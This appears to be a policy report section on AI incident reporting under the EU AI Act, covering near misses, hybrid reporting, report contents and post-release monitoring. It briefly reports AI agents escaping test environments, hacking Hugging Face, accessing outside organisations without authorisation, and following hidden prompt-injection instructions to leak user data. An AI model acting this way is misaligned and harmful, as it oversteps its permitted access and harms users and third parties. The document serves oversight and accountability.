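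The first test of Article 55 concerns incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

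*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. On one reading, this exemption covers an unreleased model in an internal test; on the other, it does not apply here, because the Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. However, neither company had planned a real-world test, and the text does not make clear whether the exemption still applies when a laboratory test becomes one by accident.

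The two incidents are known either way, because the companies disclosed them. The exemption matters more for an escape whose damage nobody outside the company notices. If the Act does not cover such an escape, the company can decide whether to tell anyone. New kinds of failure are also likely to appear first in tests of unreleased models, so official reports might contain no examples of them until after release.

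### Whether people would report near misses

The European duties apply only after harm occurs. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI developers and deployers should also share near misses, through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system modelled on aviation's. Media reports come too late to prevent the harm they describe. Developers and deployers can learn the same lesson from a near miss before anyone is hurt, and they can see which safeguard worked.

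Companies already publish some near misses, but they have reason to choose flattering ones. Anthropic's account of the agent that nearly ended training jobs on hundreds of processors appeared in an announcement about the automatic check that caught it. Companies have less to gain from describing cases in which only luck prevented damage. A confidential reporting system could collect those cases if it gave people a good enough reason to use it.

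Protecting people who report incidents from punishment may do less to encourage reporting in AI than in aviation. A pilot can protect their licence by filing a report. An engineer who gives an AI agent too many permissions has no licence to protect and mainly fears their employer, which isn't bound by a regulator's promise not to punish. The company fears lawsuits as well as fines. Unless the law also keeps reports out of court, a plaintiff could use one as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

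Confidentiality would protect a company's reputation only if readers could not guess which company a report was about. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, the pilot is hard to identify because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a useful description of a failure might identify the company. Leaving out enough detail to prevent this could also leave out what a developer needs to write a rule.

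The workload would depend on what counts as a near miss. If a company reported every action that its automatic checks blocked, most reports could be false alarms, since dangerous actions are rare. If engineers wrote up cases by hand, they would probably choose the memorable ones. A company could instead review a random sample of blocked actions and report the real dangers, which would limit the work without favoring memorable cases. The sample would still leave out near misses that no check blocked.

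Reporting can work well when these obstacles are small. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike is easy to recognise, and the pilot is rarely to blame. The hospital figure of about 4% comes from events that are harder to recognise and often reflect badly on a colleague. Many failures of AI agents are probably more like the hospital events.

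### Mandatory and hybrid reporting

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reports leave too much out. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) point to American healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reports left incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. A duty to report also protects companies that disclose their incidents from looking worse than rivals that stay silent.

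Penalties give a company a reason to report an incident that others are likely to discover. They are less effective when only the company could know about the incident, because it can interpret "serious" narrowly or avoid investigating. Under the crash-reporting order, companies have reported many trivial crashes, apparently because a crash is observable and they don't have to decide whether it was serious. A similar rule for agents could partly solve the problem by requiring a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment or uses a credential that nobody gave it. This would add near misses as well as harms to the record, but it would miss a rounding error that looks like ordinary work.

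Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid of mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All reports would use the same basic categories, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. This should produce a less skewed record, because people in different positions see different harms, as staff and patients did in the Dutch hospitals.

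Wei and Heim also note that at least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports to the bird-strike data. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. If an AI agent deletes a file, the model's developer might have the reasoning trace, the cloud provider might have the deletion request, and only the customer might know what the file was worth.

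Learning and punishment still conflict when channels are combined. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both are rare, because the threat of fines discourages the voluntary reports that learning depends on. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports on general-purpose models and can seek fines. Aviation avoids the conflict by dividing the two jobs between NASA and the FAA.

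A hybrid would also cost more to run. Staff would have to match reports of the same event, or a widely noticed failure would enter the training set several times. Someone would have to tell the public about the system and read the reports they send.

### What a report on an agent must contain

A report that an agent "deleted important data" doesn't contain enough information for a developer to write a rule. Ezell and colleagues describe the information investigators need to establish the cause of an incident. They separate what companies should include in the report from what they should keep in case investigators ask for it, because complete logs often contain private or commercially sensitive material.

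| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | All inputs and outputs, including prompts, reasoning traces and actions, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System details | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes to each version |
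| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | Each attempted action, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool information could help settle disputes like the one over PocketOS, because it would show how the agent got the token and what the token permitted. In the hypothetical case of the lost drafts, a record of the folder's state could show that no other copy existed. An ordinary command log would omit that information.

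Ezell and colleagues group causes into system factors, such as training and the code around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, which are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. One incident can involve all three. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's data to a stranger. The system lacked a filter, the page was malicious, and the agent treated the page's text as a command. A training label that can record all three causes could support a filter, a block on the website and a limit on sending data.

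Public accounts often do not establish the cause of an incident. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, the assistant may have failed to distinguish the instruction hidden in the email from a user's request, or it may have recognised the difference and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the logs and reasoning traces to tell which happened. They add that a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so even a complete report may leave some doubt.

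The European Commission's draft form for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), asks when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report it. From these dates, analysts could see how long reported harms take to surface and estimate how many reports about recent harms are still to come, as actuaries do with claims. The estimate would not include harms that nobody ever detects.

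Reporting duties and active searches both depend on logs that still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept records for 30 days by default, but could keep them for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. The incidents that a company already recognises are therefore the easiest to investigate later. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt for no retention. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem.

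### Looking for harm that nobody reported

Only a search can find harms that nobody has detected. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the EU's voluntary code of practice includes the same provision for companies with systemic-risk models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies how to analyse the monitoring data. The July amendments give the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. Meanwhile, a provider could treat a review of complaints as monitoring, which would repeat the bias in the complaints.

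The most direct search is to review a random sample of ordinary use, but this is expensive for rare harms. A language model could screen far more sessions and flag only suspicious ones for human review. This would save money and expose fewer private conversations to human readers, but the model would miss any kind of harm it could not recognise, so reviewers would still need to check some of the sessions it did not flag.

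Customers who opt out of data retention also limit the search. Suppose they account for 20% of use, and a random sample of the rest finds harm in 5% of sessions. The overall harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how often harm occurs in the sessions of customers who opted out. Banks, hospitals and law firms may be especially likely to opt out, and a mistake there could do serious harm. A developer could narrow the range by asking a few of these customers to review samples of their own sessions and share only the totals.

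Surveys can reach people who noticed a harm but never reported it, and they do not require access to private logs. But they need many respondents. If an AI system had harmed one person in 1,000 in the past year, a survey as large as NHTSA's, with 32,734 people, would find only about 33 people who were harmed. Surveys also miss harms that people never noticed, such as when a renter is unknowingly overcharged by a few dollars.

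Detecting discrimination usually means comparing outcomes across groups, which may require data on ethnicity, health or religion. The amended AI Act now allows a wider range of companies to use such data, for a wider range of systems, when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These limits protect the people concerned, but they also prevent another developer from checking the result or training on the same cases. The law permits this search but does not require it, so a lender can still choose not to check whether its model discriminates.
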